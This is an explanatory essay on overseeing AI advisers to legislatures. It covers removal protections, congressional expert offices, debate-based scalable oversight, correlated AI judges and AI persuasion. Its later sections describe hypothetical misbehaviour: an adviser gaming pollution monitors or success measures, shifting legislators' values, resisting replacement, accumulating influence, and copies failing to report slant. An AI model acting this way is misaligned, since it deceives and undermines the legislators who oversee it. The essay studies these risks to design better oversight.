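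Publishing votes can also encourage officials to dissent for the wrong reasons. In July 2025, for the first time since 1993, two Federal Reserve governors dissented at the same meeting. Both wanted lower interest rates, as did President Trump, who had appointed them and would soon choose the next chair. They may well have believed what they said, but a public vote is seen by whoever controls the next promotion as well as by voters.

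### Two rulings on who can be fired

Until June 29, 2026, American law protected the heads of many agencies from dismissal in roughly the way it protects the Fed's governors. That day the Supreme Court decided two cases on whether the president can dismiss such officials.

*Trump v. Slaughter* concerned Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission. The law let the president remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that this protection violated the Constitution, and it overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had allowed it. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be free to dismiss the agency leaders who exercise it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future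 of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), executive power includes issuing binding rules, deciding cases in-house and suing in the government's name. Dozens of commissions do these things, so the president can probably now remove their members without cause. The Court left open how the ruling affects specialised courts such as the Tax Court, and did not directly address lower-ranking officials.

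*Trump v. Cook* arose from President Trump's attempt in August 2025 to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, for allegedly making false statements on mortgage applications before she joined the Fed. Cook denies the allegation. Brookings' *Fed independence after Trump v. Cook* notes that journalists found other loan documents in which she had correctly described the property as a vacation home. The Court voted five to four to let Cook stay in office while the lawsuit continues. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) sets out three holdings: courts can review whether the president had cause, a governor must have notice of the charges and a chance to answer them, and Fed governors' protection from removal without cause is constitutional.

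The majority justified the exception on historical grounds, comparing the Fed with the First and Second Banks of the United States, early national banks that private shareholders largely controlled. Brookings finds this history superficial and concludes that a majority of the justices simply thought political control of interest rates would be too damaging. Chief Justice Roberts's opinion supports that reading, since he warns in it against sowing doubt about one of the world's most important financial institutions.

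An exception based on monetary policy has unclear limits, because the Fed also regulates banks. A footnote leaves the Fed's existing powers in place but suggests that Congress may not be able to add new ones "attenuated from monetary policy". Jones Day's *SCOTUS* reports that Justice Barrett asked in dissent whether all the existing powers are closely enough connected to monetary policy and, if not, whether they are grandfathered in. Dismissed members of the board that regulates credit unions are already testing the exception's limits with a challenge that relies partly on the board's similarities to the Fed, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation.

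The protection may also be easier to get around than it sounds. The Court did not fully define "cause". It called for a substantial threshold that depends on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties, and warned that any past misstep could otherwise become a pretext. Axios' *The Fed's independence is still on the line* (2026) points out that a future president could still remove a governor by finding a minor lapse and holding a hearing run by loyalists. The administration has since set up a three-member committee of its own appointees and advisers to consider the charges against Cook. ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reports that Cook's lawyer called it a façade for a decision already made. The hearing is due on December 14, according to Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t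 Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026). If the president then dismisses Cook, the courts will have to decide how far to examine whether the stated reason is a pretext.

Congress gave these commissions broad powers on the understanding that no president would control them, and *Slaughter* changes that bargain after the fact. Justice Gorsuch noted that taking the powers back would probably take a veto-proof majority, because few presidents would sign away their own authority. Congress can still slow an agency down, for instance by requiring a quorum or the consent of a commissioner from the minority party. Caputo thinks the ruling helps voters know whom to blame but sacrifices competent government.

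### Advice that a legislature can score

A legislature could give an AI adviser a narrow mandate, like a central bank's, for questions whose answers will soon be known and beyond dispute, such as next year's tax revenue or the number of people who will claim a new benefit. Choosing the right limit on airborne particles is not such a question, but it depends partly on questions that are. For example, an adviser can forecast what the air monitors in a given city will record two years after a rule takes effect, and the committee can compare the forecast with the readings.

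Legislators also face a temptation on these questions like the one in Barro and Gordon's model. A majority that wants to cut taxes before an election would like a high revenue forecast. If it can rewrite the adviser's instructions, everyone else will discount the adviser's forecasts, even an honest one that happens to be high. The legislature then loses a useful forecast without any gain to the majority. The legislature would do better to set the adviser's instructions at the start of its term and let only a body outside the majority's control change them.

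Walsh's performance contract may suit an AI system better than a person. No legislature could fine a governor enough to matter, but a developer can train a system directly on a score. For forecasts of yes-or-no events, a suitable penalty is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. If a programme has a 70% chance of going over budget, an adviser that reports 70% has an expected penalty of 0.21, the lowest possible, while one that reports 90% has an expected penalty of 0.25. But the committee would have to wait for the outcomes of about 165 such forecasts to have an 80% chance of telling the two advisers apart.

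Acting on a forecast can also make its score misleading. If the adviser warns of a 70% chance of overspending and the committee prevents it, the adviser looks wrong because the committee heeded its warning. Central banks deal with this by publishing forecasts that assume a particular path for interest rates. A committee could likewise ask for one forecast if it does nothing and another if it passes the bill, then score only the forecast for the course it takes. A worse problem is that an adviser with some influence over events can improve its score by steering people towards the outcome it predicted.

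Protection from dismissal needs a different design for an AI adviser. Opponents of a Fed governor had to search through old mortgage papers to find grounds for removal. Anyone who wants to replace an AI adviser that has answered 100,000 questions can find a hundred embarrassing answers in an afternoon, and some of them will be real mistakes. A rule that allowed replacement "for cause" would therefore protect the adviser only if cause meant its overall record, compared with a named alternative's on the same questions. Somebody would also have to enforce the rule. A board in the US executive branch that only supervised an adviser might fall outside the reasoning in *Slaughter*, because it would issue no binding rules and bring no lawsuits, but the Court has not made that distinction.

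### Publishing forecasts, disagreements and questions

Past forecasts are the easiest to publish and probably the most useful. They let outsiders see whether the adviser is usually too optimistic, and whether its errors grow before elections. The committee should publish each forecast before the outcome is known and state which version of the system produced it. Otherwise, a supplier could later present only the accurate ones.

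An AI adviser has no colleagues to dissent from it, so a committee has to get dissenting views by asking several systems. Suppose four of them forecast inflation of about 2% and a fifth forecasts 4%. The average, 2.4%, matches none of the forecasts and hides the fact that one is much higher than the rest. The committee should publish all five, along with the assumption that accounts for most of the gap. This would help legislators see, as with the Fed's members, whether the systems disagree about how the economy works or have put different weights on inflation and jobs.

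Publication made the Fed's newer members more cautious because they had careers to protect. It might also make an AI adviser more cautious, because a developer that expects hostile headlines may train its system to stay close to conventional opinion. A committee's staff can test for this by rerunning 500 old questions with a note that the answers will be public, and counting how often the recommendation moves towards the consensus. Separately, the reasons a system writes for publication may not match what produced its answer.

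The greater harm may be to the people who ask the questions. After 1993, the Fed's members asked 29% fewer questions in the policy discussion. A legislator who knows that every question to an AI adviser will appear online the next day won't ask naive questions or ones that test the other party's argument, and those are often worth asking. A delay like the Fed's five years would protect some of the freedom to ask them. A legislative committee could publish the adviser's forecasts at once and its members' conversations with the adviser later.

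### What a narrow mandate leaves out

A mandate limits an agency's aims, but its decisions can still affect much else. When a central bank raises interest rates to reduce inflation, it also changes house prices, the exchange rate, unemployment and the interest the government pays on its debt. If public debt equals a year's national income, each extra percentage point of interest eventually costs the government 1% of national income a year, which is more than many programmes that legislators spend months debating.

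An agent with a narrow goal also has no reason to protect anything outside it. If one policy would produce 2.0% inflation and 9% unemployment, and another 2.1% inflation and 5% unemployment, an agent that cares only about a 2% inflation target will choose the first. The European and British mandates add secondary goals to address this, but central banks may pursue these only where price stability permits. In practice, central bankers use judgement, and they know that a legislature could rewrite their mandate if they applied it too literally. An AI adviser trained to maximise a single score might be more literal than any central bank governor, unless its developer also trained it to weigh what the score omits. Somebody would then have to set those weights, and Tucker would leave that to elected politicians.

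An AI adviser's answers can have even wider effects than an interest rate, because many offices may use the same system. Suppose five committees, responsible for taxes, pensions, health, transport and defence, each ask it how fast the economy will grow, and each gives it a mandate covering only that committee's subject. If the system's forecast is typically wrong by half a percentage point, all five budgets are wrong in the same direction. With five independent forecasters of the same quality, the errors would partly cancel, and their average would typically be about 0.2 points. No committee made the adviser responsible for the whole budget, but the adviser's forecast affects all of it, and each committee would find nothing unusual in its own records.

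## Giving the legislature its own expertise

When several committees rely on the same forecast, someone has to be responsible for checking it, and a legislature can hire expert staff to do so. Staff who answer to the legislature reduce the information gap between it and a better-informed agent, whereas narrow mandates and annual budgets only limit what the agent can do.

### Offices that check the executive's figures

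Until 1974, Congress got most of its budget figures from the President's budget office. That year, during a dispute with President Nixon over spending, it created the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) to produce its own. The CBO is most useful when the executive would prefer a different answer. In 2025, the White House argued that its main tax and spending bill would reduce deficits, while the CBO estimated that it would add about $3.4 trillion to them over ten years. Congress passed the bill, but according to CBO's *Testimony on the Congressional Budget Office's Request for Appropriations*, the agency had supplied its analysis before members voted.

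The GAO audits what agencies have already done. In one case, described in its *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), it recommended that the Social Security Administration share its full list of dead people with the Treasury so that the Treasury could stop payments to them. Congress allowed this for three years. The Treasury calculated that it had identified, prevented or recovered $109 million in payment errors in the first year, and Congress made the arrangement permanent.

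The GAO credits its work with $62.7 billion of financial benefits in 2025, about 77 times its appropriation from Congress. This is the GAO's own estimate, and some of the savings would have happened without it. But even if nine-tenths of the savings had other causes, the rest would be worth several times what Congress spends on the office.

### What Congress lost in 1995

For two decades Congress also had an Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), with about 140 staff. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw its work. Its staff consulted outside experts and affected groups, then set out the options without recommending one. In 1988 the OTA warned that President Reagan's planned missile defence system might fail catastrophically the first time it was used in war, an assessment the Pentagon was unlikely to volunteer.

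Republicans won both chambers of Congress in 1994 after promising to shrink the government, and they closed the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, saving about $22 million a year. Critics had complained that its reports often arrived too late to affect a vote. Universities and the National Academies could still write long studies, but Congress lost a staff that understood both the science and the decisions committees had to make.

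The GAO has taken over part of this work. It lists 44 technology assessments since 2019, including unfinished ones, on subjects from air quality sensors to generative AI. That is about six a year. The OTA produced roughly 750 studies, or more than 30 a year, though its total includes shorter papers.

### Fewer experts, and whether more would help

*House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023* (Petersen, 2023) uses telephone directories to count House staff. Committee staff fell by 38% over the period, although total House staff rose by about 5%. Most of the fall came in 1995, the year the OTA closed, when committees lost 689 of their 1,947 staff. Brookings' *Vital Stats* shows a similar decline at the GAO. In members' own offices, *When Interns Become Infrastructure* (Awan) finds that permanent entry-level jobs are disappearing, while interns and other temporary staff now make up about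 19% of the workforce. Only 13% of interns since 2009 have stayed in the House or returned to it, so the House loses most of what they learn.

| Staff | Earlier | Most recent |
|---|---|---|
| House committees | 1,891 (1977) | 1,170 (2023) |
| House entry-level posts | 1,883 (2016) | 1,574 (2025) |
| GAO | 4,905 (1975) | 3,353 (2026), with 3,210 planned for 2027 |
| CBO | – | 274 (March 2026), due to fall to about 268 |
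| OTA | About 140 (1995) | None |

Agencies are losing experts too. GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) reports that nearly 378,000 federal employees left in 2025 and about 127,000 joined. These losses may narrow the gap in expertise between Congress and the agencies, but only by making the agencies less capable.

Some evidence suggests that a legislature's capacity changes how the executive behaves. In *Legislative Capacity and Executive Unilateralism* (2016), Alexander Bolton and Sharece Thrower studied presidents' executive orders from 1905 to 2013. Before the mid-1940s, when Congress had few staff, presidents issued more orders when they faced a hostile Congress. After Congress expanded its staff and reorganised its committees, presidents issued fewer orders when Congress was hostile. Much else changed in the 1940s, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of staff. The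 pattern fits Huber and Shipan's finding that state legislators need resources to restrain a hostile governor through detailed laws.

In *Congressional Incentives and the Administrative State*, Menashi and Epstein (2024) doubt that more staff would change much, because members have lasting reasons to leave policymaking to agencies. A member who gains more from blaming an agency than from understanding it will not read a better briefing. Staff probably help most when members already want to intervene but do not know how.

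Members may also have reasons to weaken their own experts. In May 2025 the GAO found that the Transportation Department had unlawfully withheld money for electric vehicle chargers. House members then tried to cut the GAO's budget nearly in half and limit its power to sue over withheld funds. The GAO's head said the cut would have eliminated at least 2,200 jobs, or 63% of its staff, according to MeriTalk. Roll Call's *Legislative branch hearing sidesteps last year's drama* (2026) reports that the attempt failed.

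### Who checks the legislature's experts?

A budget analyst who works for Congress is also an agent, and may favour a particular economic theory, hope for a job in the industry under study, or choose a cautious estimate to avoid embarrassment. Menashi and Epstein warn that Congress can itself become bureaucratic, with lawmaking "dominated by an expert, unelected staff". If members need experts to check the agency, they seem to need more experts to check those experts, and so on.

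The questions can get simpler as they pass from the agency to the auditor to the legislator. The EPA has to decide which limit on fine particles best protects health. A GAO auditor can ask whether the agency's estimate of deaths uses the studies it cites. A member of Congress can then ask which assumption matters most, and whether changing it would change the answer. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI. A lawyer can easily check a system's conclusion that a rule is consistent with one court decision, but would struggle to check that it is consistent with all of them. The essay advises agencies not to use AI output when checking it would take as much effort as doing the work.

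Separate careers for auditors and agency staff also help. The EPA, for example, cannot promote a GAO auditor or cut the auditor's pay. The GAO's head serves a nonrenewable 15-year term and can be removed only for cause, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *Comptroller General Dodaro's Final Testimony Underscores Why Congress Needs a Strong Watchdog*. A separate career makes the auditor and the agency less likely to lean the same way for the same reason, though it doesn't make the auditor neutral.

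Finally, members can check some of the experts' work later. The CBO publishes comparisons of its past forecasts with what happened, so members who know no economics can see whether it usually overestimates revenue. This works much less well for estimates of deaths from air pollution, where members can never fully avoid needing experts to check other experts. They have to rely on asking simpler questions and on consulting experts with different careers.

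### Understanding a decision and knowing who made it

In the article that proposed the dossiers and audits described earlier, Caputo also argues that AI could help courts, legislators and the public understand complex administration. Caputo calls this "scrutability". Decisional scrutability means outsiders can understand the evidence, assumptions and trade-offs behind a decision. Responsibility scrutability means they can identify the official or institution responsible for it.

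People can know who is responsible for a government decision without understanding the reasons for it, and the reverse is also possible. *Trump v. Slaughter* made it clearer that the president answers for what many agencies do, but it doesn't help anyone understand why the limit on fine-particle pollution should be 9 micrograms per cubic meter rather than 8. An AI system might explain the evidence for 9 very clearly and still leave readers unable to tell whether an official, a contractor or a model chose the value assigned to a life saved.

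According to Caputo, earlier technologies let agencies do more but left scarce human experts to make sense of the results, while AI can work on the complexity itself. Caputo proposes a database of major rules and their records that congressional staff could question in ordinary language. They might ask what drives a cost estimate, which alternatives the agency considered, or how the conclusion would change if the agency gave future illness more weight. The system could also alert members when an agency reads an old law in a new way, before a lawsuit reveals it. The GAO, the CBO or a revived OTA could run it.

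This would not make government simpler, because the complexity would move into models, tests and monitoring, which specialists would audit on behalf of legislators and judges. Caputo expects AI to help most with routine decisions such as benefit claims, and less with technical rules. When a choice depends mainly on values, AI should show what is at stake and leave the decision to people, because an apparently neutral recommendation can hide a political choice.

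Caputo acknowledges that an agency could use such a system as propaganda by stressing a rule's benefits and describing the alternatives unfairly. The supplier could also gain leverage over the government. A legislature can reduce the risk of propaganda by running its own system on the agency's original records. But members may be less inclined to question an explanation once they understand it.

### AI in legislatures in 2025 and 2026

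Legislatures have started to buy tools of this kind, though mostly for general office work. In September 2025 the US House announced that it would give up to 6,000 staff access to Microsoft's Copilot assistant for a year. Italy's Chamber of Deputies presented tools that summer for researching legislation and drafting amendments. The GAO is developing and testing AI for its audits and thinks other congressional offices could use some of the results. It shares its experience through a Legislative Branch AI Working Group, and says it needs to invest in AI because it will have fewer staff to meet the same demand.

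There is little public evidence on whether any of this has improved oversight. Experiments provide better evidence on the underlying question of whether people or weaker AI systems can use AI to assess a system that knows more than they do.

### Can a weaker judge assess a stronger system?

Debate is one much-studied method, in which two AI systems defend opposing answers and a less capable judge picks one. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 507 people and several AI judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated questions about unfamiliar scientific and technical developments, such as whether supersonic airliners once had an established market. Judges chose between two statements before and after reading the debate. For comparison, some judges instead questioned a single AI advocate, which defended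 the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others.

| Judge | Format | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual people | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Individual people | One advocate | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, weighted vote | Debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% (could be chance) |

The single advocate, which resembles a committee's usual AI adviser, did not help. Debate helped, but individual judges still chose the wrong statement more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their accuracy started below 50% partly because the researchers arranged for about half of them to begin with a mistaken belief about the subject. A committee would benefit more from the group result, although about a third of those answers were still wrong.

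*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes an experiment using programming problems and logic puzzles whose right answers could be established. One AI system proposed a solution, a second copy of it criticised the solution, and a weaker AI judge decided whether the solution was correct. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points out of 100 in three of five pairings and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them.

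The critic helped even when the judge was much less capable than the system it was judging. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the judges, could solve only 12.5% of the logic puzzles, while that system solved 62.5%, and the critic raised the judge's score by 14 points. Further rounds of argument brought no measurable improvement. Committee staff might therefore get most of the benefit by asking a second system for one critique and checking the specific errors it alleges. A faulty calculation is easier to check than a judgement about how much to trust an epidemiological study.

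Very weak judges may need a format other than debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports that the weakest judges did 6.3% better on average when two AI advisers worked through their disagreement together than when they debated, while stronger judges did about 3% worse. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that a deliberately weakened AI judge gained more from extra rounds of debate but was also much less robust. In one set of debates, the critic routinely invented quotations and easily swayed the judge.

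In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how the chance of successful oversight changes as the gap in ability between the overseer and the overseen model grows. They had AI models play games against one another as overseer and opponent, then related each model's results to its score on a public ranking of general ability. At a gap of 400 points, where users would be expected to prefer the stronger model's answers about ten times in eleven, oversight through debate had an estimated success rate of only 51.7%, even when intermediate models could each check a slightly stronger one. In the other games, which included finding hidden flaws in computer code, oversight usually failed. The estimates generally fell further as the gap widened.

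These figures extrapolate from simple games played by models that are now old, so they are a poor guide to today's exact odds. Their direction is more informative, as is an encouraging result from the main debate test, in which more capable judges did better but more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. If that holds for newer systems, a legislature would gain more from improving its own judges than it would lose from an equal improvement in its adviser.

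People can also improve on the results of an AI that is more accurate than they are overall. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this on checking 1,918 factual sentences written by AI. Individual people were right 75.1% of the time and an AI checker 87.7%. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people's majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Using their verdicts for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Accuracy rose to 91.3% when people saw the AI's search results and quotations, but when they also saw its verdict and confidence, they relied on it too much.

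The benefit faded as people improved with practice, and the more leading kinds of help eventually made them less accurate. A committee that adopted this method would have to keep testing it. It would also need an adviser that was less confident when it was wrong, and a slanted adviser might not be.

### When adviser and checker make the same mistakes

A second AI system is much less useful as a checker if it shares the adviser's errors. Suppose an adviser is wrong on 100 of 1,000 questions, and the checker catches 80% of the mistakes it does not share and none of those it does. If the two systems share no mistakes, 20 will get through, compared with 60 if they share half.

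Adding more checkers helps less when they tend to make the same errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) examined ten AI judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.21, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. If every pair of *n* judges has the same correlation *r*, together they provide about as much evidence as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent judges. Ten judges are then equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. As *n* grows, this number approaches 1/*r*, so even a thousand such judges would be equivalent to fewer than five. In up to 28% of the paper's comparisons between systems, one system seemed significantly better only because the analysis ignored shared errors.

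A checker from another company is not fully independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that general language models and specialised grading models from different suppliers made correlated errors, and that using the suppliers' higher-tier versions did not remove the correlation. Shared training material may be responsible, though some of the apparent errors could reflect disagreement among the human graders. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges tend to overrate models less accurate than themselves, particularly those from the same company, because they accept wrong answers they would have given too. The judges also tend to underrate models more accurate than themselves. A committee's checker could therefore approve mistakes it would have made itself and object to some of the adviser's best advice.

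If the EPA drafts a rule with one company's model and congressional staff check it with the same model, any slant the company introduced could affect both the rule and the review. The company also has a commercial reason not to sell a checker that makes its adviser look bad. Congress could require its support agencies to use a different supplier from the agency under review, but they would have to know which models that agency used, including any built into products sold under other names.

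Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure each judge's accuracy and find the mistakes the judges share. For a committee, these might be old forecasts whose outcomes are known, or memos in which staff have planted errors. The people who write the examples must be able to recognise a mistake that every AI system misses, so a legislature cannot leave the job to its AI advisers. The writers would also have to keep the examples secret and replace them regularly, since a supplier could train its next model on any that leaked.

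## Where the comparison fails for a far more capable adviser

Expert staff, rival suppliers and secret test questions help a legislature only if someone on its side can still recognise bad advice. Principal-agent theory depends on the same condition, and on several others that economists seldom mention because human officials meet them so easily. Researchers disagree about how much the theory can show when the agent is an AI system far more capable than its principal.

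### Are smarter agents worse agents?

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes a slow catastrophe in which AI systems become very good at reaching goals that are easy to measure. A system can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not how to help Bob decide whether he should. Christiano fears that such systems would gradually steer institutions away from what people want, and that some would seek influence for themselves. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson replied that this is a prediction about agents failing the people they act for, and that the very large literature on such failures gives it little support.

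Hanson distinguishes agency rents from agency failure. Agency rents are what an agent earns beyond its normal pay because neither the principal nor rival agents can see everything it knows and does. Agency failure means that the principal gets less of what it wants. Hanson finds it plausible that both grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. Suppose an adviser's work is worth 100 to a committee, which loses 10 to agency problems and keeps 90. If a better adviser's work is worth 200, a proportional loss would be 20 and the committee would keep 180. The committee would be worse off with the better adviser only if it lost more than 110, which is over half the value. Hanson knows of nothing in the literature that predicts losses growing so fast.

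The literature identifies conditions that make agency harder, such as hidden information, noisy outcomes, impatience, agents who are one of a kind, and agents who can easily coordinate. Intelligence is not among them. The models typically assume perfectly rational agents, yet those agents earn only modest rents. Hanson gives the example of a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers, where it is far from obvious that the child would do better with stupid ones. Hanson concludes that anyone who thinks AI is radically different has to argue for that view.

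### What the models leave out

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson point out that perfect rationality doesn't make an agent more capable than its principal, because principal-agent models usually assume the principal is just as rational. The models also assume the principal knows every action the agent could take. The theory therefore covers an agent that knows more facts, but rarely one that can think of actions the principal never imagined. After a long search and conversations with specialists, Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent.

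The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives an example in which people ask a machine to reverse the acidification of the oceans, and it invents a catalyst that does so but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. A principal in a standard principal-agent model would have known about the catalyst and forbidden it. A committee could face a milder version of this problem if it asks for the cheapest way to bring recorded particle levels down to 9 micrograms. The committee has filters and plant closures in mind, but the adviser proposes a new schedule for the power stations that moves most of their pollution to hours when the monitors are not sampling.

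Carlier and Davidson also point out that the theory measures what agents earn but not what they do with it afterwards. Christiano told them that the scenario does not require unusually high rents, since AI systems could build up influence from ordinary rents and use it later. The size of an agent's rents therefore does not show whether the agent will turn on its principal.

Hanson was not persuaded. He argued that real principals are often unaware of what their agents can do, and that if this caused losses existing models could not explain, economists would have had good reason to build models that included it. His argument has some force for the gaps in ability that exist between people, but much less for larger gaps that nobody has observed. Carlier and Davidson doubt that new models would help with those, because the modeller would have to write the unforeseen action into the assumptions.

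Neither side can settle the question of catastrophe from the literature. The dispute is still useful to a legislature, because several of the conditions Hanson lists, such as easy coordination, depend on facts about AI systems that researchers can check.

### Recognising a bad outcome

To reward, penalize or dismiss an agent based on results, a principal needs some sign, even an unreliable one, of whether the result was bad, though it doesn't have to understand the agent's work. Legislators usually have such a sign. Rost (2026) points out in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that a central bank's overseers can see whether inflation is on target, and that their staff economists can help them judge the bank's explanation.

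An AI adviser that forecasts tax revenue meets this condition too. One that recommends a particle limit may not, because the health effects take decades to appear, but the same is true of the EPA. The AI adviser becomes a different case when it also influences how the committee measures success. A far more capable system could anticipate and shape those measures, and Rost adds that it might be the only party able to tell whether a measure still captures what people care about. Suppose a committee judges its air policy by hospital admissions for asthma, and the adviser recommends treating more patients at home. Admissions would fall even though the air was no cleaner. Staff would probably notice this, but to catch a subtler version they would need help from the adviser they were trying to check.

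The best reply comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that an authority is legitimate if following it helps people act on reasons they already have. People can judge this from the authority's record without reconstructing its reasoning, so a legislature could confine its adviser to subjects with clear outcomes. Rost calls this the most promising route to legitimacy for AI in government, but says it gets harder as the capability gap widens. The restriction would also exclude most of the questions on which legislators want help, and a good record on revenue forecasts is weak evidence that an adviser is reliable on pollution limits.

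### Preferences that the adviser can change

The models of advice assume that the committee's values stay fixed, though its ideal policy may depend on facts it does not know. This assumption holds well enough when the advisers are officials, because each official lobbies only a few legislators, and those legislators also hear from the official's rivals.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers told the model which position to argue for, and participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after. The average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points relative to people who had no such conversation. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions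 would have moved it by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. In a follow-up with one model a month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

If support for a bill were spread evenly from 0 to 100 across the 435 members of the House, and members voted yes above 50, a shift of 9.4 points would change about 41 votes. Real members answer to parties and voters, so they would probably move much less, but far fewer than 41 votes can decide a close bill.

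The models persuaded mostly by supplying information. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it only to persuade, while tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point. But in the most persuasive conditions, models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion, since telling one model to make things up did not make it more convincing. Still, a committee that checked only whether a memo contained many factual claims would be rewarding a trait associated with inaccuracy.

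Newer systems are also more persuasive than professional campaigns. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, by Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), reports two experiments with 19,145 people in the United States. Conversations with four models raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20 percentage points, while a campaign video raised it by 13.5. The video lasted a minute at most, which gave the chatbots an advantage, but a committee's adviser would also have more than a minute. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI conversations made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition, although the effects on people's actions were uncorrelated with the effects on their attitudes.

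A model that nobody has told to persuade may have much less effect. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people to divide a possible £97 prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the choice with ChatGPT, some with another person and some with nobody. Participants rated ChatGPT as more rational and trustworthy than the human advisers, but donations averaged £26 after talking to ChatGPT, £28 after talking to a person and £30 with no discussion, and the differences could be due to chance. ChatGPT affirmed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, which may be why it changed little. With about 150 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a shift of a few pounds.

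Changes in opinion are not always a problem for the theory. A legislator who learns that filters cost more than expected may favour a looser limit without any change in values. Hackenburg and colleagues measured agreement with policies, which reflects both beliefs and values. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) examined values more directly and reports that, in an experiment with 200 adults, a brief conversation with an AI model temporarily shifted participants' priorities towards personal concerns.

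If an adviser changed a committee's values, the committee would misjudge the adviser. Suppose the committee's ideal limit is 8 micrograms and the adviser's is 10, a bias of 2. After months of the adviser's memos about electricity bills, the committee's ideal moves to 9 while the adviser's stays at 10. The bias is now 1, so the ally principle suggests giving the adviser more freedom, and the committee's tests will show that the two agree more often.

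Warnings offer some protection. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a short notice that AI models can have motives besides accuracy and may present evidence selectively. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) similarly found that people are harder to persuade when they think the model is politically biased. Legislators, who deal with lobbyists every day, may need the warning less than most people. But the warning works by making people distrust the model, and a committee that distrusts its adviser also benefits less from sound advice. A better defence is for members to write down, before they consult the system, what they want and how they would trade asthma cases against electricity prices. They can later check whether their priorities have changed, and ask why.

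### Penalties and what the adviser wants

A penalty deters an agent from misbehaving if the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds the agent's gain. If an official gains 1 from slanting a recommendation and the legislature catches half of these cases, any penalty above 2 is enough. If it catches one in fifty, the penalty has to exceed 50. Dismissal is usually the worst penalty a legislature can threaten, so as the agent's work gets harder to check, the penalty needed eventually exceeds any the legislature can impose.

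Penalties may not deter an AI adviser, however large they are. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) applies the law and economics of agency to AI systems that act on people's behalf. It cites the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who wrote that "robots don't necessarily care about money". An AI system need not care about prison or disgrace either. Developers could try to train a system to care about such things, but Kolt warns that this might create the conflict of interest that penalties are supposed to control. For example, an adviser that valued its computing budget would have a reason to recommend longer studies, and one that valued staying in service would have a reason to resist replacement.

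Kolt adds that incentives often address the wrong problem. Human agents tend to cause harm because they want something different from what their employer wants, whereas AI systems often fail because a task is unlike anything in their training. A bonus does not help an adviser that cannot do the work. Monitoring has limits too, since few people can follow a system that works faster and on a larger scale than they do. If a second AI system does the monitoring, any failure will do more damage once people trust the arrangement. Monitoring also only finds problems, so someone must still be able to correct them.

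Penalising the developer would restore much of what the theory needs, because the developer does care about money and reputation and can retrain its system. But fines still have to be larger when slant is harder to detect. If outsiders can trace only one slanted recommendation in fifty, a fine of fifty times the gain might bankrupt the developer, while the developer might treat a smaller one as a business expense. A developer may also not know that its system is slanted. Fines would then encourage it to look for the kinds of slant that regulators can find, which are not necessarily the most harmful.

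### Twenty officials and twenty copies

Government secrets often come out because officials disagree with one another. Suppose 20 officials know that an agency has slanted its analysis, and each has an independent 5% chance of telling a reporter or a committee. The chance that at least one does is 64%. If the analysis came instead from 20 copies of one AI model, and they shared whatever disposition determines whether to report a slant, the chance may be only 5%, even if the copies never conspire.

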